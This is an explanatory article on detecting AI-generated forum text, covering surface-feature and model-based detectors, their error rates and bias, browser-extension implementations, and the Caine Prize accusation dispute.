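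*SurfacePrint*, from November 2026, provides the closest comparison between simple rules and a model-based detector. It uses only surface features, such as punctuation, spacing and Markdown, and not word choice. Its simplest version is a decision tree with five tests, each of which a regular expression can perform. The tests check for bold marked with double asterisks, a long dash, a formula set off with `\[` and `\]`, code inside backticks, and a backslash that cancels a Markdown symbol. No text goes through more than three tests. The tree had an AUROC of 0.75.

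The full version uses a random forest of 300 trees with 97 features, including the share of apostrophes that are curly, the share of bullet points written with a hyphen and the number of emoji per word. The researchers trained the forest on 8,000 human posts and 470 texts from each of 17 models, then tested it on other posts and texts from the same sources. Its mean AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.950 for Fast-DetectGPT, which scored the texts with two eight-billion-parameter Llama models. The forest takes microseconds per text on an ordinary processor.

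The advantage was largest for recent models. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the 17 models. The last column is for a version of the forest that deletes all spaces and line breaks before measuring the text.

| Model | Released | Fast-DetectGPT | Surface features | Surface features without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.727 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
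| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.928 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.950 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.908 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 0.894 | 0.997 | 0.973 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 0.956 | 0.998 | 0.967 |

Without whitespace, the forest's mean score across all 17 models fell from 0.983 to 0.889, below Fast-DetectGPT's. Results varied widely between models. The forest depended heavily on whitespace to detect text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but even without whitespace it beat Fast-DetectGPT on five models from 2026, including Qwen3.5 and Google's small Gemma 4.

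The researchers also trained a separate forest on each model's texts and tested it on the other models' texts, again without whitespace. The forest trained on GPT-4o mini scored between 0.85 and 0.97 on later leading models, but only 0.59 to 0.68 on models from before 2024. The forest trained on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.30 on the oldest model, which means it usually rated that model's texts as more human than the human posts. Recent chatbots from different companies seem to share formatting patterns that the older ones lacked.

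Much of this comes from post-training. The mean AUROC was 0.771 for raw versions of the models and 0.917 for post-trained versions. Olmo 3 increased the most, from 0.709 to 0.958. Gemma 4 rose from 0.754 to 0.963, Qwen3.5 from 0.840 to 0.978 and Llama 3.1 from 0.744 to 0.880. Llama 2, from 2023, hardly changed. The raw and post-trained versions received differently worded prompts, which could account for a small part of the increases.

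### Did the forest detect machines or file formats?

The human posts came from published Stack Exchange and Reddit datasets, while the machine texts came directly from the companies' programming interfaces or from models running on the researchers' own computers. If a website or a dataset's compiler changed the formatting of the human posts, the forest could use that change, rather than any difference in the writing, to tell the two groups apart.

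Several of the 97 features could have this problem. One measures how often a colon or question mark has a space in front of it. If someone had separated punctuation from words when processing a dataset, this feature would identify that dataset almost perfectly. Another measures which of two codes marks the end of a line, which depends on the software that saved the file. Deleting whitespace removes both clues, but it can't restore asterisks that disappeared when a site turned a member's Markdown into bold type. *SurfacePrint* describes the formatting as "a residue of how the text was generated", which includes the software as well as the model.

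Text from raw and post-trained models took the same route, so the route can't explain why post-training made most of the models easier to detect. It could still explain part of the 0.771 for raw models, which learn to continue human text and might otherwise be expected to format it much as people do. The route alone also doesn't easily explain the increase from older to newer models.

On a forum, a machine-written post goes through a chat window, a copy button and the forum's editor before anybody checks it. Some of these steps delete Markdown or replace curly apostrophes. A forum could repeat the test fairly by pasting chatbot answers into its posting form and exporting them from the same database as its old human posts. I expect the result would be lower than 0.983, but only running the test would show by how much.

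The comparison with Fast-DetectGPT was also uneven. The forest was trained on examples from all 17 models and on human posts from the same four datasets, while Fast-DetectGPT was given no examples. A newly trained RoBERTa classifier would have been a fairer comparison, but the test didn't include one. The forest may also do worse on ordinary prose than its average suggests, because 44 of its 97 features concern mathematics or computer code, which gardeners seldom post. The main results are broken down by model, not by type of text, so they don't show whether this happens.

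### What an AUROC of 0.983 means for a moderator

*SurfacePrint* gives no false positive rate at a fixed threshold, and the rate can't be calculated from AUROC. For example, the AUROC would be 0.983 if 1.7% of human posts scored higher than every machine text and the rest scored lower than every machine text. Any threshold low enough to catch a machine text would then also flag at least 1.7% of human posts. The AUROC would be the same if 1.7% of machine texts scored lower than every human post and the rest scored higher, but the forum could then catch 98.3% of machine texts without flagging any human posts.

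Real scores usually fall between these extremes. If the human and machine scores followed two bell curves of equal width, and false positives were capped at 0.5%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.983 would catch about 66% of machine texts. One with 0.950 would catch about 40%, and one with 0.889 about 20%. Under this assumption, removing the whitespace would make the forest miss more than two-thirds of the machine texts it caught before, although its AUROC falls by less than a tenth.

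The researchers warn that the forest will produce false positives and that nobody should use it as the only evidence in a serious decision. It also needs labelled examples from new models. A short program can help a text evade the forest by standardising its spaces, dashes and Markdown. The researchers also warn that forests trained on older models become less effective on newer ones, although their own results show a much larger loss when forests trained on newer models are tested on older ones.

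### Bender's objections to Pangram's figures

The linguist Emily Bender, who examined Pangram's accuracy claims during a dispute over a prize-winning short story, considers it misleading to report results for only machine text or only human text. In one of the company's case studies, which covers only machine text, Pangram 4 labelled 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully AI-generated and two as human. Another covers only human text and reports no false positives among 25,996 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection.

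She finds the zero especially suspicious because researchers in her field usually take a perfect result as a sign of a faulty test, such as one where some of the test texts were also in the training data. She also objects to a case study with the headline "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence is Pangram's scores for the stories. To support that headline, the company would need separate evidence of how the authors wrote the stories.

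The objection about one-sided reporting applies more to the individual case studies than to Pangram's figures as a whole, because Pangram's technical report on version 4 gives both error rates, as do Jabarian and Imas for an earlier version. The two case studies together also provide some check, since a detector that gave every text the same label would fail one of them. But a detector could still pass both by labeling anything that looks like a student essay as human, so a proper test needs human and machine texts of the same type.

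Pangram could have wrongly flagged none of the 25,996 essays by chance. If its true false positive rate were the 0.0041% in its technical report, it would wrongly flag about one of them on average, and none about a third of the time. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of no wrong flags would be about 7%. The same result would be much more surprising from a detector with a 5% false positive rate. This doesn't rule out the fault that Bender suspects, since a detector that had been trained on the essays could also produce no wrong flags.

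### Tests on text from before chatbots

The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. Any flag on text that old is almost certainly wrong. The June 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai's false positive rate was about 0.1%, even though half of the passages came from novels, so a rate measured on one collection of fiction may not apply to another.

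Epoch AI also had three models write 297 passages from a simple prompt, and each detector missed at most two. The detectors missed many more when the models imitated a particular author.

VeryFinePrint ran many stories from RoyalRoad, a web fiction site, through Pangram, which flagged none of those from before ChatGPT. Whitcomb describes a test by the blogger Cremieux, who ran Pangram on articles from the *Pan African Review* after one of its writers argued that detectors are biased against African authors. Pangram flagged none of the 150 articles from before 2024. The share flagged rose slightly in 2024 and sharply in 2025 and 2026.

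A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have a small error rate. If it flags none of *n* human texts, its false positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

| Human texts | Number | Flagged by Pangram | Highest rate that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| *Pan African Review*, before 2024 | 150 | 0 | 2% |
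| PERSUADE 2.0, tested by Pangram | 25,996 | 0 | 0.012% |

The outside tests show that Pangram's false positive rate on these kinds of text is low. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 texts without an error, and none of the tests is that large. The Epoch AI figure should be somewhat higher than 0.6%, because five passages by the same author are less informative than five by different authors.

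Pangram might recognise some old test texts instead of judging their style, because its training data contains millions of human documents and many of the test texts were public for years. Whitcomb notes that if the *Pan African Review*'s old articles were in the training data and its new ones weren't, the flags could have increased without any change in how its authors wrote. VeryFinePrint had the same concern and ran more than two million words through Pangram to look for signs of memorisation.

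A forum with a members-only section has better material for this test, because posts from before November 2022 that no outsider could download are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. The forum would need its members' permission to send these posts to a company. It would also need several thousand of them to measure a rate well below 0.1%.

Even a reliable false positive rate is an average, so it can't settle a dispute about one text. deBoer (2026) reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that Pangram labelled a 300-word section of his essay 100% AI and the full 5,000-word essay 100% human. Nearly all the tests above used texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다* (송, 2026) gives Pangram's false positive rate as 1 in 10,000 for human text, but its accuracy as only 65.17% on text that mixes human and machine writing.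 The same article reports that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has warned users against treating the detector as perfectly accurate.

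## How does a detector work inside a browser?

The tests described so far gave each detector a prepared text, but a detector running on a discussion page first has to find the posts. Several new browser extensions, which are small programs that can read and change the pages a person visits, mark or hide suspected machine-written posts. They work from the page as the browser displays it, without access to the forum's database, and no moderator checks the results before a post is marked or hidden.

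### From the page to a label

The browser stores a page as a tree of elements, such as paragraphs, links and buttons. An extension for the gardening forum could run the script below, where `score` stands for any detector, from a word-list filter to a trained classifier.

```
const done = new WeakSet();
function scan() {
  for (const post of document.querySelectorAll(".comment-text")) {
    if (done.has(post)) continue;
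    done.add(post);
    const copy = post.cloneNode(true);
    copy.querySelectorAll("blockquote, pre, button").forEach(e => e.remove());
    const text = copy.textContent.trim();
    if (text.split(/\s+/).length >= 50 && score(text) >= 0.99)
      post.style.filter = "blur(6px)";
  }
}
scan();
new MutationObserver(scan).observe(document.body, {childList: true, subtree: true});
```

The script looks only at elements that the forum's designers named `comment-text`, so menus and adverts never reach the detector. It copies each comment and deletes quotations, computer code and buttons from the copy. Otherwise, a member who quoted a chatbot's answer to criticise it could be scored on the chatbot's words. The script ignores comments of under 50 words and blurs any other comment that scores at least 0.99. The last line repeats the scan whenever the page adds an element, so comments that load later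 are also checked.

Each step can fail. If the forum renames `comment-text` in a redesign, the script finds nothing. The developer of *CleanFeed*, an extension that blurs suspected posts on X, LinkedIn and Reddit, complains that such sites constantly change their layouts. Some sites load only the first lines of a long post until the reader clicks "more", so this script would score only the opening, even if the reader later expands the post. `textContent` can also join the last word of one paragraph to the first word of the next, which gives a classifier tokens that the member never wrote.

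Extensions also differ in what they do with flagged text. *D-slop* can outline it and show its score, or fold it away until the reader clicks. The strictest setting covers the whole page, counts down and returns to the previous page unless the reader chooses "Show anyway". Imbue's *Bouncer* removes posts from a reader's X feed but keeps a list of them, with a reason for each and a button to restore it. Without that list, the reader would have no way to notice that a post had been removed by mistake.

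Labels leave the post readable but can distract from it. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins describes a week with Pangram's labels on social media, during which he stopped reading posts and looked at the labels instead.

### Fixed patterns in a few kilobytes

The browser extension *LLM Slop Detector*, by Mathias. A, contains more than 500 regular expressions in a 57-kilobyte download. About 40 are core rules, and the rest are in eleven optional packs, including ones for fiction, academic writing and patterns typical of particular models. The extension checks a page only when the user clicks a button, then underlines each match and lists the matches in a panel. It sends nothing outside the browser, although it needs permission to read every website the user visits. New rules are added only when a new version is released.

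The extension counts matches, and the reader has to account for the length of the text and judge whether a machine wrote it. It also checks text as the user types and can replace an em dash with a hyphen in one click, so a person posting chatbot text could use it to remove the signs it looks for.

*D-slop*, a 77-kilobyte detector, scores each block of text by combining five measurements: phrases typical of generated text, variation in sentence length, punctuation density, the similarity of items in a list, and phrases such as "in summary". It runs locally and downloads a rules file of about 5 kilobytes once a day. Its developer claims that the typical phrases cluster in generated text at rates people never reach. The developer of *slopstop*, which scores LinkedIn and Substack posts with similar rules, warns that polished, formulaic human writing will trigger false positives. The warning is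 more plausible than the claim, since models learned many of these phrases from people.

The store listings for *LLM Slop Detector*, *D-slop* and TheBox193's *AI Text Detector* don't give error rates. The developer of *AI Text Detector* compiled its list mostly from observation, web searches and suggestions from AI. All three tools can check a page for free without sending its text anywhere, but users have no measurements to support trusting a flag unless they test the tools on pages from before ChatGPT.

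### Small models on the reader's own computer

In *Automatically detecting AI text in my browser*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes Deckard, a Chrome extension that checks pages with a trained classifier on the user's Mac. He chose a local model because he didn't want to pay for each check or send everything his browser displayed to another company. The model runs outside the browser, in a separate program that the extension starts and exchanges messages with through native messaging. It uses 400 megabytes to 1.2 gigabytes of memory and shuts down after five minutes without use. Goedecke keeps Deckard on all the time and has noticed no extra heat or battery drain on his MacBook Pro, but he doesn't report how long it takes to check a text.

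To choose a model, he tested eight small ones on a combination of AI-detection datasets that he doesn't name. The last column of the table adds the precision each model would have if 5% of texts involved AI.

| Model | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI-involved texts caught | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 4-bit | 2.712% | 52.35% | 50% |
| EditLens RoBERTa-large, 8-bit | 2.484% | 56.06% | 54% |
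| Vanguard | 2.267% | 44.92% | 51% |
| Desklib | 3.008% | 45.04% | 44% |
| Raschka's DistilBERT | 2.598% | 39.01% | 44% |
| Raschka's Qwen3-0.6B | 2.028% | 28.67% | 43% |
| Raschka's ModernBERT | 1.698% | 21.58% | 40% |
| TMR, 8-bit | 1.595% | 19.35% | 39% |

EditLens, the smaller of Pangram's two released classifiers, caught the most AI-involved text and wrongly flagged less human text than three of the other models did. Some of the remaining differences may come from the thresholds, since TMR flagged the fewest human texts but also caught the fewest AI-involved ones.

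The developers themselves report far better figures. The model cards for Raschka's *DistilBERT AI-Text Detector* and *ModernBERT AI-Text Detector* give best validation accuracies of 99.74% and 99.71%. Oxidane reports in *TMR* that the model missed 2.58% of machine texts from RAID, the test set that also supplied its training examples. The same model missed 81% in Goedecke's test. *Gradient* (Thorat, 2026) gives AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.999 on three collections related to the training data, but an average of 0.955 on seven unfamiliar ones.

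Unfamiliar text probably explains much of the gap, as it did when classifiers trained on one set of answers were tested on another. Goedecke's phrase "AI-involved" also suggests that his test included human text with some AI editing, which is harder to detect. This could have favored EditLens, which Pangram designed to measure editing. Without the names of the datasets, nobody can check whether some models were trained on part of the test.

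Goedecke argues that these models are still useful for articles, because a few flagged passages are enough to make a reader suspicious. Suppose Deckard scores each of an article's 20 passages separately, with the error rates for EditLens. A machine-written article would almost certainly get at least three flags. A human-written one would have a 40% chance of at least one flag but only about a 1.3% chance of at least three. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a writer whose style triggers one flag is likely to trigger more. This method can't help with a short comment, which has only one passage.

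A developer can also run the model inside the browser, so the user has nothing else to install. GabeuxDev's *ai-text-detector-v1.01* is a version of the Desklib model converted to run this way. Its weights take up 1.7 gigabytes at full precision. Together, the weights and intermediate calculations exceed the 4-gigabyte memory limit of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. The converted model therefore needs WebGPU, which gives a web page access to the computer's graphics processor. Few readers would download 1.7 gigabytes to check comments, so most developers look for ways to make the model smaller.

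### How developers shrink a model, and what it costs

One way to shrink a detector for use in a browser is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher gives a post a 0.7 probability of being machine-written. The student trains on the 0.7 instead of a "machine" label, which preserves the teacher's uncertainty. *EdgeFlex-Transformer* (2025) cites TinyBERT, a student that kept about 98% of the accuracy of the language model BERT-Base while being up to 7.5 times smaller. That result doesn't cover machine-text detection, where a similar loss could matter a great deal. If a detector with 99.5% accuracy kept 98% of it, its accuracy would fall to about 97.5% and it would make about five times as many errors.

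Another method, quantization, stores each number in the model less precisely. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) gives the general formula, which with ordinary rounding is

*q* = clip(round(*r*/*S*) + *Z*, *q*<sub>min</sub>, *q*<sub>max</sub>)

Here *r* is the original number, *S* is the step size, *Z* is the whole number that stands for zero, and *q* is the whole number the software stores. "Clip" replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. Eight bits allow 256 values, but four allow only 16. With *Z* = 0 and a step of 0.004, the software stores the weight 0.1234 as 31, which stands for 0.124. Four bits need a much wider step to cover about the same range. With a step of 0.07, the software stores the same weight as 2, which stands for 0.14, an error almost 30 times as large.

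Storing each of a model's weights in 8 bits instead of the 32 used at full precision makes the model about a quarter of the size. A distilled student model 7.5 times smaller than its teacher becomes about 30 times smaller at 8 bits. *AI Text Detector (DistilBERT, ONNX INT8)* takes up only 64 megabytes this way. Its developer claims 99.4% accuracy, but about 89% on encyclopedia and computer-science text. The subject areas match those of HC3, a 2023 collection of ChatGPT answers, so these figures may not apply to newer chatbots.

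Reducing a model to 8-bit precision usually lowers its accuracy only slightly. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that most 8-bit models stayed within 2.5% of full-precision accuracy, while the loss at 4 bits depended heavily on the method and the task. In *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant* (2025), a model with half a billion parameters classified smart-home commands with about 99% accuracy at both 16 and 8 bits, but with 81.7% accuracy at 4 bits. The accuracy of a model three times as large fell from 96.9% at 16 bits to 90.7% at 4 bits.

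Detectors can be more sensitive to lower numerical precision, because a small change in a score can push it over the threshold. GabeuxDev kept the Desklib model at full precision because 8-bit storage changed some of its probabilities by as much as 0.5, and attributes this to the attention mechanism of DeBERTa, the language model that Desklib is built on. Gradient also uses DeBERTa, and Goedecke tested it at 4 bits, so lower precision may account for some of its errors. *SLOP*, a 184-million-parameter detector for browsers, uses a smaller DeBERTa and is about 170 megabytes at 4 bits. Its model card lists no accuracy figures for any precision.

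The web agency Opace runs one detector at full precision on its server and at 8 bits in the browser. Opace's *Detection rates in full* (2026) compares the two versions on 922 machine-written and 4,636 human documents. The server version caught 95.8% of the machine documents and wrongly flagged 0.97% of the human ones. The browser version caught 96.4% but wrongly flagged twice as many human documents, 1.94%. Near the main threshold of 0.9855, the two versions' scores typically differed by only 0.0002, but many human stories score just below the threshold, so even tiny shifts may add flags. A slightly higher threshold in the browser might remove most of the extra flags. The detection rates may be a little high because Opace had used 268 of the machine documents while building the detector.

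Reducing a detector's parameter count can hurt its accuracy more than lowering its numerical precision. Pangram compared its production model with the two smaller ones it released. On text similar to the training data, the 355-million-parameter version missed only 0.3% of machine texts. On the largest test set, with 7,942 machine texts, it missed 28.8%, compared with 6.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.7% for the production model. The false positive rates, in the same order, were 0.7%, 0.3% and 0.2%. On another set, of 91 human texts, the smallest model flagged nine, the middle one five and the production model none.

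Training matters as well as size. *AAIG at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Bhandarkar, Wilson and Woodard, 2025) tested detectors small enough for personal devices on text from unfamiliar sources, including deliberately altered machine text. The best one, with 135 million parameters, wrongly flagged 25% of human texts, while a RoBERTa classifier three times its size flagged 41%. Both error rates are too high for a tool that hides comments.

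Imbue's iPhone app already used Google's Gemma 4 E2B to filter posts by topic, so the company avoided a second large download by adding a 10-megabyte set of adjustments that turns the same model into a detector. Imbue's *Bouncer 2.0* (2026) reports that the detector separates human from machine text with 99.6% accuracy, against 99.8% for a larger model on the company's server. With AI-edited text as a third category, accuracy falls to 88.2% on the phone and 91.7% on the server. These figures come from Imbue's own test set. The phone takes about 120 milliseconds per tweet, so 180 short comments would take about 22 seconds if processed one at a time.

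### Sending the text to a server

A remote service can use a model too demanding to run in the background on a laptop. Pangram's extension labels posts on X, LinkedIn, Substack, Reddit and Medium as human, AI-assisted or AI while the reader scrolls. It needs an account, and live scanning cost $20 a month at launch, according to *The Pope's Warnings About AI Were AI-Generated, a Detection Tool Claims*. At Pangram 4's price per word, checking a page of 180 comments of 50 words each would cost a developer $4.50.

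The service receives much of what its users read, and Pangram has used data from its extension to estimate how much AI text people see. 404 Media reported in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that Pangram's detector labelled as much as 41% of the longer LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated, about a third of those on X and roughly a tenth of those on Reddit and Substack. People who install an AI detector may not follow typical accounts, so these shares describe their feeds better than the sites as a whole.

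Developers can limit the data they collect. Slop Squash sends the text of posts and comments to its own server, along with the site's name but not the page's address. It keeps only the result and a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and users can switch to checks on their own device. In the browser, slopstop checks every post against patterns. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), it sends a post to a server only if the reader clicks "Run AI detector". This saves money and protects privacy, but a reader has little reason to click on a machine-written post that the patterns missed. According to the store listing, no data ever leaves the browser, so one of the two descriptions is probably out of date.

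The table compares some of these tools. The error rates come from the developers, except in Deckard's row, which gives the range across all eight of Goedecke's models. Deckard uses only one of them.

| Tool | Size | Where the text goes | Human text flagged | Machine text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Slop Detector* | 57 KB | Stays in the browser | No figure | No figure |
| *D-slop* | 77 KB | Stays in the browser | No figure | No figure |
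| Deckard | 0.4–1.2 GB of memory | Stays on the computer | 1.6–3.0% | 44–81% |
| Opace, 8-bit version | Small enough for a browser | Stays in the browser | 1.94% | 3.6% |
| Pangram 4 | Too large for a browser | Pangram's server | 0.0041% | 0.34% |

The rows come from different tests. Opace's documents, for instance, were mostly long and written entirely by either a human or a machine, while Goedecke's test probably included edited text. Another extension, *Athena*, was tested on 49,480 texts of about 100 to 400 words. Its developers report that it correctly identified 98% of the human texts, 98.7% of those by GPT models and 93.7% of those by Claude Haiku.

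### What a finished page hides

A browser extension reads a forum page after the forum has converted Markdown into formatting. The forum's database may contain `**Water deeply**` as a chatbot wrote it, but the page shows the words in bold, so a regular expression that looks for the asterisks finds nothing. Of the five marks used by the simple formatting tree that scored 0.75 on raw text, only the long dash would normally survive on a forum that displays Markdown, formulas and code properly. An extension can count bold elements and lists instead, but it needs a new threshold because the site's own design may add bold type to every post.

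Publishing software can also add the signs that a detector looks for. WordPress turns straight quotation marks into curly ones and double hyphens into dashes. *LLM Slop Detector* looks for both, so it can flag characters that the writer never typed. The tag `utm_source=chatgpt.com` is in a link's address and often not in the visible text, so the script above would miss it. An extension that reads addresses may also miss it on X, which replaces links with its own short ones.

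Short comments are a harder problem. Opace tested the server version of its detector on passages by two recent OpenAI models. It caught 85% of passages with 300 to 399 words, but only 17% (29 of 172) of those with 100 to 199. It flagged none of the 732 human passages in the shorter range. Half of the short machine passages scored at least 97.3%, just below the main threshold of 98.55%, while the typical short human passage scored 9.6%. A lower threshold for short texts could therefore catch far more machine-written ones, but the developer would have to measure how many human comments it also flagged.

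Opace had only 27 machine-written passages under 100 words and caught six of them. The recommended minimum for the online demonstration of *EditLens* is 50 words, and many comments are shorter. An extension could join several comments by the same account to get enough text. This would help detect an account that posts only chatbot text, but if a member pastes a chatbot answer once a month, joining comments would mix that answer with the member's own writing and make it harder to detect.

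### One hundred and eighty comments at once

Even a small error rate can affect most pages, because an extension judges many texts on each one. The table shows what would happen in a thread with 180 human-written comments, all long enough to score, if the errors were independent.

| False positive rate | Human comments hidden, on average | Chance of hiding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
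| 2.484% (EditLens in Goedecke's test) | 4.5 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.0041% (Pangram's figure for version 4) | 0.007 | 0.7% |

At Pangram's rate, a browser detector would hide one human comment in about every 135 such threads. However, the company's figure is an average across its test texts, and comments are shorter than most of them. In the earlier tests, a previous version of Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews under 50 words. At that rate, the detector would again hide four or five human comments per thread. The errors may also affect the same people repeatedly. If one member wrote 20 of the comments in a style that the detector mistakes for a chatbot's, it could hide all 20.

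Suppose the thread also contains 20 machine-written comments, a tenth of the total, as in Pangram's estimate for longer Reddit posts. With the EditLens error rates, the extension would hide about 11 of them and leave nine visible. It would also hide four or five human comments, so people would have written almost three in ten of the hidden comments. A reader who opened ten such threads a day would lose about 45 human comments. If the extension removed comments without listing them, the reader would never know which ones were lost.

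## Which human texts are flagged and which machine texts are missed?

Wrong flags do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a forum's 1,000 members each write 100 posts a year, and its detector wrongly flags 0.5% of those posts, or 500 a year. If the errors are random, a typical member gets one wrong flag every two years. If all 500 fall on the 20 members whose style most resembles a chatbot's, each of them gets 25 a year. The false positive rate is 0.5% in both cases, so the forum's operators also need to know whose writing is being mistaken for a machine's.

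### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English writers dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven widely used detectors on essays for TOEFL, an exam of English as a foreign language. The detectors repeatedly mistook these essays for machine text and judged essays by native speakers more accurately, according to *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*, an opinion piece in Pan African Review.

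Low perplexity is one likely cause of human texts being flagged. Perplexity measures how hard a text's words are to predict. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites Liang and colleagues for the finding that low perplexity is common in non-native writing. A learner who is unsure of a rare word will often choose a common one. If a language model typically gives a fluent writer's words a probability of 0.05 and a learner's words 0.15, the perplexities are 20 and about 6.7. A detector that flags texts with a perplexity below 10 would then flag only the learner's.

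Later tests of other detectors had much better results. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its tool flagged non-native writers significantly more often only on texts below its 300-word minimum. Most forum posts are shorter than that, so this result is less reassuring for forums. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. Pangram also reported no false positives in its own test on 25,996 student essays, some of them by students who were still learning English. If 2,000 of the essays came from such students, for example, the false positive rate for that group could still be as high as about 0.15%.

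The best current classifier therefore doesn't seem to have the large bias seen in 2023, although it could still have a small one. A forum that uses a free perplexity-based tool can't rely on those results and should test the tool on its own members' posts.

A test of whether a detector wrongly flags second-language writers more often than native writers has to use posts from before ChatGPT. Second-language writers have a good reason to ask a model for corrections, so if the detector flags more of their posts from 2026, some of the extra flags may be correct.

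### Autistic writers and a detector from 2019

Several autistic writers have reported false accusations. Chambers and Kelley mention a professor whose emails were mistaken for a bot's, and a student who thought her professor had accused her because of her "formulaic" style. To look for bias in software, they collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per author, from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They ran the posts through a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2.

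The classifier flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the other posts. The autism forum posts were shorter on average, and the classifier flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. The classifier then flagged 1.7% of the autism forum posts and 1.2% of the others. After adjusting for the date and several features of the writing, they found that posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged.

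The cause is unclear. Posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, so low perplexity doesn't explain the difference. Chambers and Kelley didn't match the posts by topic, and the classifier may have reacted to what people were discussing. They also had to guess who was autistic from which forum each person posted in. Wrong guesses would tend to hide a real difference, so they suspect the true gap is larger.

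The result is weak evidence about current commercial classifiers, which have different training data. It may still apply to some free websites, because one that Chambers and Kelley tried gave the same scores as the 2019 classifier to two decimal places. The result also conflicts, for unknown reasons, with tests by Jabarian and Imas, in which a GPT-2 classifier from OpenAI flagged 95% of human passages at the same threshold of 0.5. Their passages included informal blogs and reviews, so the type of text is unlikely to explain the gap between 95% and less than 2%. One of the two teams may have swapped the classifier's "real" and "fake" scores.

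### Formulaic and much-reprinted text

Human writing that follows set forms, such as legal documents, official documents and student essays, is hardest for detectors that treat predictable wording as a sign of a machine. Bibliographies and outlines leave even less room for choice. Trained classifiers can learn that people write this way too. Jabarian and Imas included 192 human résumés in their tests. With the threshold that suited each detector best, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, Originality.ai flagged about 0.1%, and the old GPT-2 classifier flagged 69%.

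Detectors can also flag human texts that have been reprinted many times. In a 2024 test, the detector ZeroGPT labelled the US Declaration of Independence 97.93% AI-generated, according to an opinion piece in the *Pan African Review*.

*Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Pangram, scanning Melville's 1851 novel in blocks, placed 44% of it on the AI side. But when Jabarian and Imas gave Pangram 1,000 excerpts from old novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, it flagged none. At Brinsa's rate it would have flagged about 440. They tested the 2025 version and Brinsa scanned the novel in 2026, so a later change to the classifier could explain the difference, as could the way Brinsa divided the book. The 1,000 excerpts are the better evidence until somebody repeats Brinsa's scan, which anybody can do because the novel's text is free.

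A forum can avoid some of these errors by skipping marked quotations, but a member who posts a prayer or the rules of a flower show may not mark the text as a quotation.

### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later *The Atlantic* published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara suggesting that a model had written it. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write his story* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram had labelled the whole story AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem.

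*The Atlantic*'s best argument, which it gave to NPR, is that Pangram labelled the work of all 25 earlier winners 100% human. If Pangram generally misclassified African literary English as machine text, it should have flagged some of those stories. Vara also relied on Pangram's internal research, which reports a very low error rate, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). But 25 stories without a flag are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 12%. The earlier stories had also been public for longer, so Pangram might have been trained on some of them.

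Kundizeza denied using AI and told the Associated Press that the story came from his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. He responded to the suggestion that it differed from his earlier work by saying that writers don't follow one template and can improve a great deal in five years.

The Caine Prize's organisers spent a month reviewing the case. In a statement of 11 November, they said that there were four Word drafts, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and that work on the story ran from April to June 2025. An independent forensic investigator analysed the drafts' metadata, which records a file's history. The trustees found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the award stands.

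These drafts are evidence of how the text developed, which no detector can obtain from the finished story. Metadata can show when somebody worked on a file, but it doesn't establish the origin of every sentence, and finding no evidence of AI use doesn't show that there was none. Pangram infers its label from the wording alone, and the label could be wrong.

### Two charges of racial bias

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that the accusations were racist. All the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite. They included Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, who kept his Commonwealth Short Story Prize after a similar review, and the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, whom the Goncourt dropped from its longlist. Both denied using AI. The charge of racism combines two claims that need different evidence: that detectors make more errors on Black or African writers,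 and that people are quicker to suspect those writers and check their work.

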